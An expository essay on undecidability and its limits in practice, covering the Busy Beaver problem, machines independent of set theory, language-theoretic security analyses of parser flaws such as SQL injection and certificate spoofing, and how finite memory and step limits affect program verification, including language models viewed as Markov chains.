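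Poonen points out that mathematicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses. The first is about algorithms and applies to families of questions. In the second, a single statement is undecidable if a given set of axioms neither proves nor disproves it. Mathematicians also call such a statement independent of the axioms, and using "independent" for the second sense avoids much confusion.

In the first sense, a single question is trivially decidable, and *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) shows that the same is true of any finite list. With ν yes-or-no questions there are 2^ν possible lists of answers, and for each list there is a program that prints it. One of these programs answers every question correctly, so only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable in this sense.

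A question about one fixed machine can be undecidable if the machine's inputs vary. This is true of a universal machine and of some fixed sets of rules for rewriting strings. In the 1950s, Novikov and Boone independently found finite lists of symbols and rules, each describing an algebraic object called a group, for which no algorithm can determine which strings the rules can turn into the empty string. For each computer program, one can write a string that the same rules can turn into the empty string if and only if the program halts.

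A company about to ship a file reader might ask, "Will it crash on this file?" That is a single question. "Is there any file on which it crashes?" is also a single question, even though it covers infinitely many files, because the reader is fixed and the answer is one yes or no. "Which files crash it?" is an infinite family of questions, one for each file, and this family may be undecidable if the reader is Turing-complete. A firm that sells a tool for answering "Is there any file on which it crashes?" also faces a family of questions, because its customers submit different readers.

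The two senses of "undecidable" are connected. Suppose a program can list all the axioms, and the axioms never prove a wrong answer to any question in a family. If they settled every question, an algorithm could answer each one by listing theorems until it found the answer, and the family would be decidable. So every undecidable family contains questions that the axioms cannot settle. Poonen notes that there must be infinitely many, since an algorithm could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions.

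If a machine halts, we can prove it from ordinary axioms by checking a record of its run. So if a machine's halting can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms, the machine must run forever.

### The Busy Beaver problem

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced a problem that splits the halting problem by number of states. For each n, there are finitely many Turing machines with n states and two symbols, so those that halt when started on a blank tape have a maximum running time, S(n), measured in steps. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide which of these machines halt by running each for S(n) steps, because any machine still running after that will never stop. An algorithm that could calculate S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

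The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another five-state machine that takes more steps before halting. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that an online collaboration completed in 2024.

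There are about 16.7 trillion rule tables with five states. The collaboration cut them to 181,385,789 by filling in a rule only when a running machine first reached it, and by skipping copies that differed only in the names of their states. It identified the machines that halt by simulating them. For most of the others, it wrote deciders, which are algorithms that recognise particular kinds of endless behaviour. Nearly all of these find a set of configurations that the machine cannot leave, and that includes the starting configuration but no halting one. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe.

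No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before entering an endless loop, so no simulation could have reached that point. A contributor known as mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports that volunteers finished a Lean version in July 2026, most of which Marcelo Fornet had translated with the AI model Claude. People now know whether each five-state machine halts on a blank tape, and the undecidability of the halting problem did not prevent them from finding out.

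The sixth value, S(6), is still unknown, and its lower bound is too large for ordinary notation. A tower of about eight tens, each the exponent of the one before, gives the height of a second tower of tens. The second tower gives the height of a third, and S(6) is larger than the third. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. AI has had a larger part in settling six-state machines than it had for five-state ones.

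Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, illustrates the difficulty. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that summarise its run exactly. The rules track a reserve *a*, which starts at 0, and a number *b*, which starts at 4. If *b* is even, *a* grows by 2 and *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2. If *b* is odd, *a* falls by 1 and *b* becomes (3*b* + 3)/2. The machine halts if *b* is odd when *a* is 0. The first pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36).

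Nobody has proved whether Antihydra, a machine whose rules resemble the Collatz map, ever halts. If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, its reserve would grow by half a unit per round on average. Using this model, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that the reserve ever runs out at about 5 × 10^−224,394,395. They also warn that bad probabilistic models can give a halting probability of 1 for machines that provably run forever.

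Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a system based on the AI model Gemini to find and prove similar rules for eleven other six-state machines. The rules turned each machine's halting question into one about arithmetic but did not answer it. Reachability for generalised Collatz maps is undecidable, but that theorem concerns an infinite family and leaves open whether ordinary mathematics can settle Antihydra. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative to suggest that these machines lie at the edge of what the standard axioms can prove. Blanchard and colleagues, in the spirit of Brady's failed prediction, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

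### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A machine with 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine tests these numbers in order and halts if it finds one that isn't, so proving the value of S(25) would settle the conjecture.

Another machine, with 744 states, halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function connected with the primes, is false. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* recounts, so this machine runs forever. The question of whether it halts was just as decidable before the proof, but nobody could prove which answer was correct.

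Some machines run forever, but the usual axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove that they do. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added, is the standard foundation of mathematics. A machine can list every proof in ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it can't prove that the machine runs forever.

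ZF can't prove the value of S(n) for that machine's number of states either. If it could, following the machine for S(n) steps would prove in ZF that the machine never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* explains that adding the axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same machines non-halting.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example of such a machine, with 7,910 states. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement by Harvey Friedman, who had not published the proof that the statement is independent. Later the same month, Stefan O'Rear had a machine with 748 states. By August 2025 the smallest known machine had 432 states, and in October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found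 the 215-state machine and used Claude to formalise the result.

In November 2026 theHigherGeometer passed on news of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is a different set theory from ZF, so the machine doesn't lower the record for ZF.

The smallest n for which ZF can't prove the value of S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. The lower bound is 6 because the proof for five states can be carried out in ZF. Scott Aaronson conjectures that the threshold is at most 20. These limits depend on the axioms. Anyone who accepts that ZF is consistent should also accept that the 215-state machine runs forever, and ZF with an added axiom stating that ZF is consistent proves it.

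Even when a question about an infinite family of systems is decidable, that may guarantee less than an engineer would hope. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) studied quantum systems on a square grid. Each site has d basic states, and the same rules apply between all neighbours. A system is frustration-free if, for grids of every size, some state of the whole grid gives every neighbouring pair its lowest possible energy. For each d, these systems form an infinite family because the interaction strengths can vary.

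Shiraishi proved that for each d there is a cutoff size L(d) such that any system that passes the test on a grid of this size passes on all grids, so testing one finite grid decides the question. But for some fixed d, no algorithm can determine whether such a system has a spectral gap, which roughly means that the gap above its lowest energy doesn't shrink to zero as the grid grows.

Yet no algorithm can calculate L(d) for every d. Shiraishi also used Wang's tiles to construct a system that is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent. For that system's value of d, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists, but if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any specific number is large enough.

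## Why checking inputs fails when inputs act as programs

Most software accepts files and messages from strangers and checks them before acting on them. If a program is Turing-complete, the question of which inputs are safe can be undecidable, in which case any check that always finishes will misjudge some inputs. In 2011 a group of security researchers argued that facts like this explain why some kinds of software keep having new vulnerabilities no matter how many their developers fix. They call their approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

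In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues start from formal language theory, in which a language is a set of strings. The valid inputs to a program form a language, and the code that accepts or rejects inputs is a recogniser for it. A parser is a recogniser that also works out the structure of the input, such as which number is a length and which text is a name. An attacker looks for an input that makes the program carry out a computation its developers did not expect. If no algorithm can recognise the valid inputs, programmers' checks can only approximate the right answer, and attackers can exploit the errors.

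Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* that every input is a program for the code that reads it. In a weak sense this is true of any device whose state changes in response to input, including a vending machine. The difficulty of checking inputs depends on how many different computations they can select. If a program reads only a two-digit number, a tester can try all hundred inputs. But a document format that allows scripts lets anyone who sends a document write a program, so predicting what a document will do is as hard as predicting what a program will do.

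For the most expressive formats, validating inputs is essentially the same as verifying programs. The claim appears in the call for papers for LangSec's 2021 workshop, where it covers inputs in general, which overstates the difficulty of validating simple formats. Formal language theory provides a way to tell the two kinds of format apart.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

A grammar is a finite set of rules for building strings. Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the kind of grammar that can generate them, and each level corresponds to a kind of machine that can recognise the languages at that level.

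A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can check that a text has the form of a date, but not whether brackets match if they may nest to any depth, because it would have to store how many are open. A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove items only at the top. It can match brackets by adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket.

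A deterministic pushdown automaton has at most one possible move at each step, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts a string if some series of choices leads to acceptance. Recognising palindromes such as abba requires nondeterminism because the automaton has to guess where the middle is. Sassaman and colleagues treat "deterministic" as a synonym for "unambiguous", which means that each string has only one possible structure. The terms are not equivalent, because an unambiguous grammar can generate the even-length palindromes even though no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise them.

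A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that may use only as much tape as its input occupies. It can check that a string consists of some a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's, which a machine whose only memory is one stack can't do. A full Turing machine can also recognise languages for which no algorithm can always decide whether a string belongs, such as the set of programs that halt.

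| Languages | Example | Machine | Does a string belong? | Are two languages the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | dates in a fixed format | finite-state machine | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | matching brackets | deterministic pushdown automaton | decidable | decidable |
| Context-free | even-length palindromes | nondeterministic pushdown automaton | decidable | undecidable |
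| Context-sensitive | equal runs of a, b and c | linear bounded automaton | decidable | undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | programs that halt | Turing machine | undecidable in general | undecidable |

Membership in a context-sensitive language is still decidable because a tape of fixed length has only finitely many configurations, and an algorithm can explore them all. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a technical report by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), places most network protocols at this level or above because many messages state their own length, so one part of the message determines the structure of another. However, a 16-bit length field has only 65,536 possible values, and a very large finite-state machine could handle them all. The classification is a better guide to how a programmer would have to write the parser than to what is possible in principle.

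### When two parsers have to agree

Recognition becomes undecidable only on the last level of the table. Comparing two languages becomes undecidable much earlier, with nondeterministic pushdown automata, as a reduction from the halting problem proves.

1. Take a machine M and an input w. Write a complete record of a halting run as one long string, listing the configurations in order but writing every other one backwards.
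2. Build a nondeterministic pushdown automaton that accepts every string that is *not* a correct record of M halting on w. It guesses where the error is, stores one configuration on its stack, and compares it with the next as it takes the symbols off again. They come off in reverse order, which is why every other configuration is backwards.
3. Translate this automaton into a grammar G, which a standard procedure can do.
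4. If M never halts on w, no correct record exists, so G generates every string. If M halts, G misses the correct record.
5. An algorithm that could compare G with a grammar that generates every string would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

For deterministic context-free languages, an algorithm can tell whether two languages are the same, but none can always tell whether one contains the other.

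Testing will eventually expose any difference between two parsers that always finish, but for the more expressive languages, no general method can confirm agreement for every pair of parsers that agree. This matters for security because systems often pass the same message through several programs. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such a system is safe only if all its parsers give the message the same meaning.

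### SQL and the WITH RECURSIVE clause

Applications send queries to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types text into a web form, the application pastes it into a query, and the text changes the query's structure. For example, a quotation mark inside a name may end the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command.

Developers often try to filter out dangerous text with regular expressions, which describe only regular languages and so can't track arbitrarily deep nesting. Several research tools had the same weakness because they modelled an application's legitimate queries with finite-state machines. The inventors of one such tool justified this by arguing that nested constructions did not occur in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four in the PostgreSQL grammar, including rules for balanced brackets.

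The WITH RECURSIVE clause lets a query define a table in terms of itself. A query for everyone who works under a manager can start with the manager's direct reports, add the people who report to them, and repeat until a round adds no new rows. The table can grow, each round depends on the rows already there, and nothing limits the number of rounds. The clause therefore provides what a universal computer needs, and Andrew Gierth used it to write a cyclic tag system in SQL.

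From this, Sassaman and colleagues conclude that recognising SQL has become undecidable and that validating it in general is hopeless. This conflates whether a text is a well-formed query with whether that query will finish running. The first question depends only on the grammar, to which WITH RECURSIVE adds a few rules. The technical report itself notes that PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all use deterministic context-free grammars. Their parsers can therefore always decide whether a text is a well-formed query, even if the query would run forever.

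If a database has unlimited storage, it is undecidable whether a well-formed query will finish, because a recursive query can add a row for each step of a Turing machine's run and finish if and only if the machine halts. The same is true of ordinary programming languages, where a compiler can reject programs with syntax errors but cannot always determine whether a valid program will stop.

Operators of a website that lets strangers submit whole queries need to know what the queries will do. If the site only inserts a customer's name into a fixed query, it only has to check that the name hasn't changed the query's structure, which is decidable. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson presented a tool for this in 2005. It takes a set of queries known to be good, removes from SQL's grammar every rule they don't use, and generates a parser for what is left. Sassaman and colleagues write that the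 method gives complete security from SQL injection. But the parser doesn't check whether the values in a query are appropriate, so a request for another customer's order could still pass if it had the right form.

The tool uses PostgreSQL's own grammar, which ties it to one version of the database but avoids the risk that a filter with its own grammar may parse a query differently from the database. PostgreSQL had a vulnerability of this kind in 2006. If a filter treated each byte as one character while the database treated several bytes as one, the filter could accept text in which the database ended a quotation earlier than the filter did.

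### Certificates with two meanings

When a browser connects to a bank, it uses an X.509 certificate to verify that it has reached the right site. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain name in it. The authority and the browser both parse the name, usually with different software.

Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, looked for names that different programs would read differently. No tool could generate a parser from the rules for encoding certificates, so programmers had written their parsers by hand. When a certificate listed several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer also accepted others in the list, and Firefox accepted a wildcard at the end that matched every name. An authority that checked only the first name could therefore sign a certificate that was valid for somebody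 else's site.

Programs also differed in how they handled the null character, a byte with the value zero. Some store a text together with its length, so they can treat a null character like any other. Others treat it as the end of the text. Suppose the owner of badguy.com applies for a certificate whose name is www.paypal.com, then a null character, then .badguy.com. The authority reads the whole name, confirms that the applicant controls badguy.com, and signs. A vulnerable browser stops reading at the null character and accepts the certificate as valid for www.paypal.com.

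Bratus and colleagues describe a similar failure in Android. One program checked the signature on an app package and another installed the contents, but they read the compressed package's contents differently, so an attacker could get unsigned content installed.

None of these programs had to solve an undecidable problem. Each finished and gave a definite reading, and people found the differences by trying unusual inputs on more than one program. Moxie Marlinspike discovered the null-character problem independently. Sassaman and colleagues reply that individual bugs look random until somebody compares parsers systematically, and they recommend giving two implementations the same input and comparing the structures they produce.

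They also blame Postel's law, advice from the early internet that programmers should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Programmers who follow it tolerate different mistakes, so more programs can communicate, but they are less likely to interpret a faulty message the same way.

### Weird machines

Attackers often describe their work as programming. A crafted input makes the target run pieces of its own code in an order nobody planned, and the attacker uses these pieces as instructions. This unintended computer is called a weird machine. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defined the term precisely.

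Dullien begins with the machine the developer meant to build, which has a finite set of states and permitted moves between them. The real program emulates this machine on a processor. Some processor states represent states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during moves between them. All remaining states are weird states, which correspond to nothing in the design. A programming error or a hardware fault may put the processor into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its ordinary operations to data they were never meant for, and each further input acts as an instruction. An exploit is a series of inputs that uses this unintended machine to violate a security property.

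This definition doesn't require the weird machine to be Turing-complete. Dullien models all real software as finite-state, and argues that what matters is whether the attacker can break a security property, which may take very little computing power. The definition is also narrower than that of Bratus and colleagues, who include unintended computers made entirely of normal features, such as the data that tells Linux how to load a program into memory. Like the page-fault tables of x86 processors, this data is Turing-complete even when well-formed, and it can rewrite code after the code's signature has been checked.

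In 2021, Google's Project Zero analysed an attack on iPhones in which spyware arrived in a message and exploited an error in the software for JBIG2, an old compression format for scanned pages. JBIG2 has no scripting language, but its decoder can combine parts of an image with logical operations. The attackers used the error and tens of thousands of these operations to build a small computer inside the decoder, and ran the next stage of their attack on it.

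Dullien also showed that a programmer can sometimes rule out an exploit. The example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret back. The attacker may interrupt the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of its memory outside a few protected cells. Dullien wrote two versions of the server:

- One keeps the pairs in linked lists, in which each entry stores the address of the next. Flipping one bit can shift an address by one cell, so that the server takes a secret for a password. After a few more messages the server gives the attacker another user's secret.
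- The other keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning every time. Here the bit flip gains the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary messages would. With more than four billion possible passwords, that many guesses succeed about once in 430,000 attempts.

Both servers do the same job, but the slower one is safer because it stores no addresses for an attacker to corrupt. The proof depends on two lemmas about which states an attacker can reach, and Dullien leaves readers to check these lemmas against the code. Readers can do that for 45 lines, but few commercial programs are short enough to check this way.

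### An attack on a universal Turing machine

Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*, looked for the simplest system in which crafted data can take control, and found one in a textbook, the universal Turing machine that Marvin Minsky published in 1967. Its single tape holds the simulated machine's data, current state and rule table. It keeps track of its place by temporarily replacing 0s and 1s with letters.

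Johnson treated the rule table as a trusted program and the simulated data as untrusted input. If the data contains the letters that Minsky's machine uses for bookkeeping, the head can end up in the wrong part of the tape. Johnson constructed data that makes the machine run a program hidden in the data instead of the one it was given. The attack works for nearly every program that the machine could simulate.

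This is a vulnerability because the user controls only the data. The simulated program in Johnson's demonstration just counts in binary, so its user should not be able to make it do anything else.

The halting problem has little to do with this failure. Johnson's first remedy is to check that the data contains only 0s and 1s, which a finite-state machine can do. Another is to delete rules that the machine doesn't need. Minsky left the most common rules implicit, which created about 70 unnecessary ones, and the attack relies on nearly 30 of them.

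Johnson says that the vulnerability has no practical consequences but suggests that computers may have an inherent tendency towards such flaws, since one turned up in a machine so small. The example counts against blaming these flaws on complexity alone, but it is weak evidence for a general tendency because it is a single design whose designer wasn't trying to make it secure.

### Ten vulnerabilities from 2020

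If LangSec is right about where vulnerabilities come from, its categories should fit the vulnerabilities found in practice. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) examined ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and sorted them into three groups.

Some programs accepted invalid input. A Thales communications module refused requests for certain protected files, but its check worked only if the file path was correctly written, so an extra slash bypassed it. Other programs mishandled valid input. When one photograph was set as wallpaper on certain Android phones, the colour of a single pixel caused an overflow in a brightness calculation, and the phone restarted every time it loaded the wallpaper. A 17-year-old flaw in Windows servers that look up internet addresses also involved valid input, because a valid record could be too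 long for a 16-bit number to express its length.

In the remaining cases, parsers disagreed about the same input. Apple's iOS had at least four parsers for one text format, and they differed on where a comment ended. An app could therefore hide a list of special permissions from one parser while another read it. A related attack could change what a signed PDF displayed without invalidating its signature.

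Ali and colleagues argue that strict grammars and generated parsers would help with problems like these, but their study can't show how much. They don't explain how they chose the ten cases, they sorted them into categories themselves, and they didn't rebuild any of the products to see whether the attacks would fail. They also didn't compare the ten with vulnerabilities unrelated to input. The study shows that the categories can describe real failures, but not what share of all failures they cover.

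The cases also don't support the strongest version of the theory. Ali and colleagues trace none of them to an undecidable problem, and several involve simple arithmetic on lengths. A perfect recogniser for valid images would have accepted the wallpaper. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that LangSec can't prevent some common memory errors unless invalid input triggers them, and report that, as far as they know, developers had hardly adopted it.

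Undecidability implies only that no general method can find all of a protocol's vulnerabilities. Sassaman and colleagues went further, claiming that it makes any amount of programming or testing unlikely to uncover the full range. How close programmers come with a particular product is an empirical question, and they can fail badly even with formats that are easy to recognise.

### Whether the halting theorem applies to running programs

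Edgar Daylight, a historian of computing who blogs as egdaylight, raises a more basic objection. The halting theorem is about mathematical objects, and Daylight thinks computer scientists too often treat it as a fact about the software on people's computers. *Analysis Tools and Michael Hicks*, another post on the blog, distinguishes physical objects such as laptops, technical artefacts such as C programs, and abstract objects such as Turing machines. A lecture by Daylight on the halting problem mainly criticises confusing a model with the thing it models, and an accompanying article applies this criticism to LangSec.

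One of Daylight's examples is the same textbook by Minsky, which states that no computer program can decide for every computer program whether it will stop. Minsky adds that this holds only for computers with essentially unlimited storage. Daylight replies that the statement also assumes that a computer program is the same thing as a mathematical program, and that a Turing machine is the right mathematical program to compare it with. An engineer could instead model the same program with a weaker formalism in which every program halts.

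Whether a program stops can depend on the model used for its integers. Suppose a program starts with x = 1 and keeps adding 1 for as long as x is greater than 0. It never stops if x can be any whole number, but it stops after about 2.1 billion additions if x is a 32-bit number that jumps from its largest value to its most negative one. Daylight points out that some tools for analysing programs assume unlimited integers and others assume fixed-width integers, and recommends using both kinds of tool.

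Daylight also shows that even eminent computer scientists have been careless about the theorem. In 1965 Christopher Strachey published a short proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it stops, and concluded that no function giving the right answers exists. H. G. ApSimon objected that the function exists by definition, since each program either stops or doesn't. As Daylight explains, Strachey's argument shows only that no program can compute it.

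The best reply came from an anonymous referee who rejected a paper by Daylight in 2016. The referee wrote that a reference to a programming language conventionally means the abstract mathematical object, and that this causes no trouble because researchers can now define entire languages unambiguously. Daylight answers that the convention is harmless only for people who remember it is a convention, and that something impossible in a model may still be possible in practice.

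The referee's reply is sound for claims about programs as their language defines them. If a company advertises a tool that decides halting for every program in a language with unlimited memory, the theorem shows that the claim is false without anyone having to examine a physical computer. Daylight's distinction between models and machines gives no special reason to doubt this result, because it applies equally to Ohm's law and to every proof that a program is correct.

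The objection about the choice of model is more damaging to LangSec, because its claims about undecidable inputs assume unlimited memory, which no product has. Its account of weird machines doesn't depend on that assumption, as Dullien's finite servers show, and neither does its advice to keep input formats simple.

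## What finite memory and time limits change

The objection that no real device has unlimited memory applies well beyond file formats. It appears in Weird Things' *yes, you there, please step away from the theoretical computer science…*, a reply to the journalist Noah Shachtman, who had written that nobody could build a universal checker for software flaws because Turing had shown that no program can tell whether another will run forever. The reply was that a real program has limited memory and can't run forever, so it has a limited number of states, and engineers can test for what might happen on the actual machine.

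The objection is correct about decidability, but whether anyone can run the deciding algorithm depends on how many states there are.

### Running until a state repeats

Take a device with n bits of memory that receives no further input and does nothing at random. Its memory, including the processor's own registers, can hold 2^n different patterns, and each pattern determines the next. If the device is still running after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a pattern and will never stop, so an observer only has to run it and count the steps. The counter needs only about n bits, so the check takes little memory, but it can take a very long time, even at a billion steps per second:

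| Bits of memory | Possible patterns | Time to run through them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook, which contains the universal machine Johnson attacked, considers a machine with a million two-state parts, which has about 10^300,000 states. Minsky suspected that arguments based only on finiteness have little significance at such sizes. De Mol similarly says that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

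The figures in the table are upper limits. A program that counts down from ten stops after ten rounds, however much memory the laptop running it has. An observer has to allow for the full 2^n steps only when nothing known about the program narrows the search.

### The number of contexts in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When the window is full, each new token displaces the oldest one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the contents of a full window determine the probabilities for the next window. Generating text is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state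 alone determines the probability of each next state.

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens has (10^5)^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, possible full windows. Including shorter contexts increases the total by only about one part in 100,000. Yet storing one full window takes only about two megabytes.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues studied language models in this way in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024). For GPT-3, a 2020 model with a far smaller window, they counted about 10^9,632 possible transitions between contexts, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. They also trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. It had only 14 contexts, so they could try every one and write out the full transition table.

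If a model picks tokens at random, a repeated window does not prove that it is in an endless loop, because it can continue differently the next time. If the software always picks the most likely token, testing for a repeated window works, but it may take 10^5,000,000 steps.

Finiteness allows some general theorems. Zekri and colleagues prove that the influence of a model's prompt fades if the model keeps generating for long enough. Their toy model needed about 300 steps at an ordinary randomness setting. Their general bound on how fast the influence fades depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in as many steps as the window has tokens. For the larger model, the probabilities of reaching each of the 10^5,000,000 windows sum to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1 in 10^5,000,000. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing until that model has written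 more than 10^5,000,000 tokens.

### Bounded halting

Most users would be satisfied to know whether a program stops within a certain time. Bounded halting is the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input within n steps. It is decidable, but its complexity class depends on how n is encoded.

Bounded halting is the problem of deciding whether a program halts within a given number of steps. The limit is part of the input, and we measure running time against the input's length, so the problem's complexity depends on how we write the limit. If we write a limit of one billion as a row of a billion marks, the input is longer than the number of steps to simulate, and in this form the problem is in P. In ordinary digits the same limit takes only ten symbols, and each further digit multiplies the number of steps by ten. Bounded halting is then as hard as any problem solvable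 in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

The notation used for a limit affects what "efficient" means, because engineers write limits in digits, so a short program can contain a very large limit. A billion steps still take the same time to run, whatever the notation.

Bounded halting also becomes harder when the program has choices to make, which in validation can stand for inputs that nobody knows in advance. Klingler, van der Eyden and colleagues (2022), in *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard*, ask whether some series of choices makes the program stop within a time limit written in unary, as a row of marks. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If stopping represents a crash, a crashing input is easy to check but may be very hard to find. If the limit is written in digits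 instead, most problems of this kind are NEXP-hard.

Klingler and colleagues explain why so many undecidable problems have NP-hard bounded versions. One example is a puzzle by Emil Post in which each domino has one string on top and another below. The player lays dominoes in a row, using as many copies of each as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, placing "a" over "ab" and then "ba" over "a" spells "aba" in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists.

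The undecidability proof translates each machine into a set of dominoes whose solution spells out a halting run. Klingler and colleagues show that in their version a machine can halt within n steps if and only if the dominoes have a solution of at most (n + 1)(n + 2) pieces. This limit grows only quadratically with n, so the same reduction proves that the puzzle with a limit on pieces is NP-hard. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether multiplying at most n matrices from a list can give a matrix of all zeros. These limits make the problems decidable, but they may still be too hard to solve in practice.

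### Predicting a program without running it

In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, Pressler (2016) adapts the proof of the halting theorem to show that no predictor can do better than step-by-step execution on every program.

1. Fix a limit n. Suppose that a program H correctly answers, for every program p and input x, whether p stops on x within n steps, and that H itself never takes more than n − 2 steps.
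2. Write a program G that, on input y, runs H on the pair (y, y). If H outputs "no", G stops one step later. If H outputs "yes", G goes through n more steps before it stops.
3. Run G on its own text. If H outputs "no", G stops within n − 1 steps, so H was wrong. If H outputs "yes", G is still running after n steps, so H was wrong again.

The sketch leaves out overheads, such as the time G needs to copy its input. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a rigorous version for Turing machines in 1965. Later improvements left only a logarithmic factor between the time in which an algorithm can solve the problem and the time in which none can. So a general predictor might be slightly faster than simulation, but it can't be much faster in every case.

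Many individual programs have shortcuts for finding out what they will do, so Pressler's conclusion that nobody can know this faster than by running the program applies only to methods that have to work for every program. The Busy Beaver collaboration found a shortcut for a five-state machine whose run is far too long to simulate. Some cellular automata have shortcuts too. Suppose a cell becomes 1 exactly when one of its two neighbours is a 1 and the other is a 0. The same rule, applied to the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right, gives its content after 1,024 steps without computing the steps in between.

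A system without such shortcuts is called computationally irreducible. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) define this formally. Roughly, a system is irreducible if nobody can compute its nth state without passing through something close to all the earlier ones. They prove that no method can then compute the nth state faster than simulation. It is hard to prove that a particular system meets the definition. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) lists Rule 110 and Langton's ant as candidates that still lacked a rigorous proof, although both are Turing-complete.

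### Step limits, growing storage and small controllers

A hard limit on steps guarantees that a program stops, but not that its output is acceptable. Pressler gives an example program of about ten lines in which every loop counts down to an end. Given an even number greater than 2, the program looks for two primes that add up to it and crashes if there are none. It always stops, but proving that it never crashes for numbers of any size means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to do for about 270 years when Pressler wrote. At that time, people knew whether it could crash for 32-bit numbers but, according to Pressler, not for 64-bit ones.

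Pressler adds that a programmer can give every loop in any program a counter that ends the loop after 2^100 rounds. The program is then certain to stop, but users will never notice the difference, and the program is no easier to check. This also reduces the benefit of building only AI systems that are certain to halt. A small limit is more useful, because a program that must stop within 20 steps and reads one bit per step can read at most 20 bits of input, which leaves a tester only about a million cases to try.

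The unlimited model is a fair idealisation of a device that can rent more storage or call on outside tools, because the device's design sets no fixed number of states. Turing took a similar view of real computers. In a 1947 lecture, he said that infinite memory had been essential to his theoretical arguments, and that machines such as the ACE, which he had designed, could count as practical versions of the theoretical machine.

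A program that passes a check for one amount of memory may still misbehave with more. For example, a program might simulate a machine M and delete a customer's files if M halts. On a server with 16 gigabytes, the simulation may run out of memory before M halts, so even a perfect check for that server would find nothing wrong. With 32 gigabytes, M may halt, and the program would then delete the files. To approve the program for every amount of memory, a checker must determine whether M ever halts, and no algorithm can do that for every M. The same problem applies to checking a language model that can write files and read them back, even though its context window is finite.

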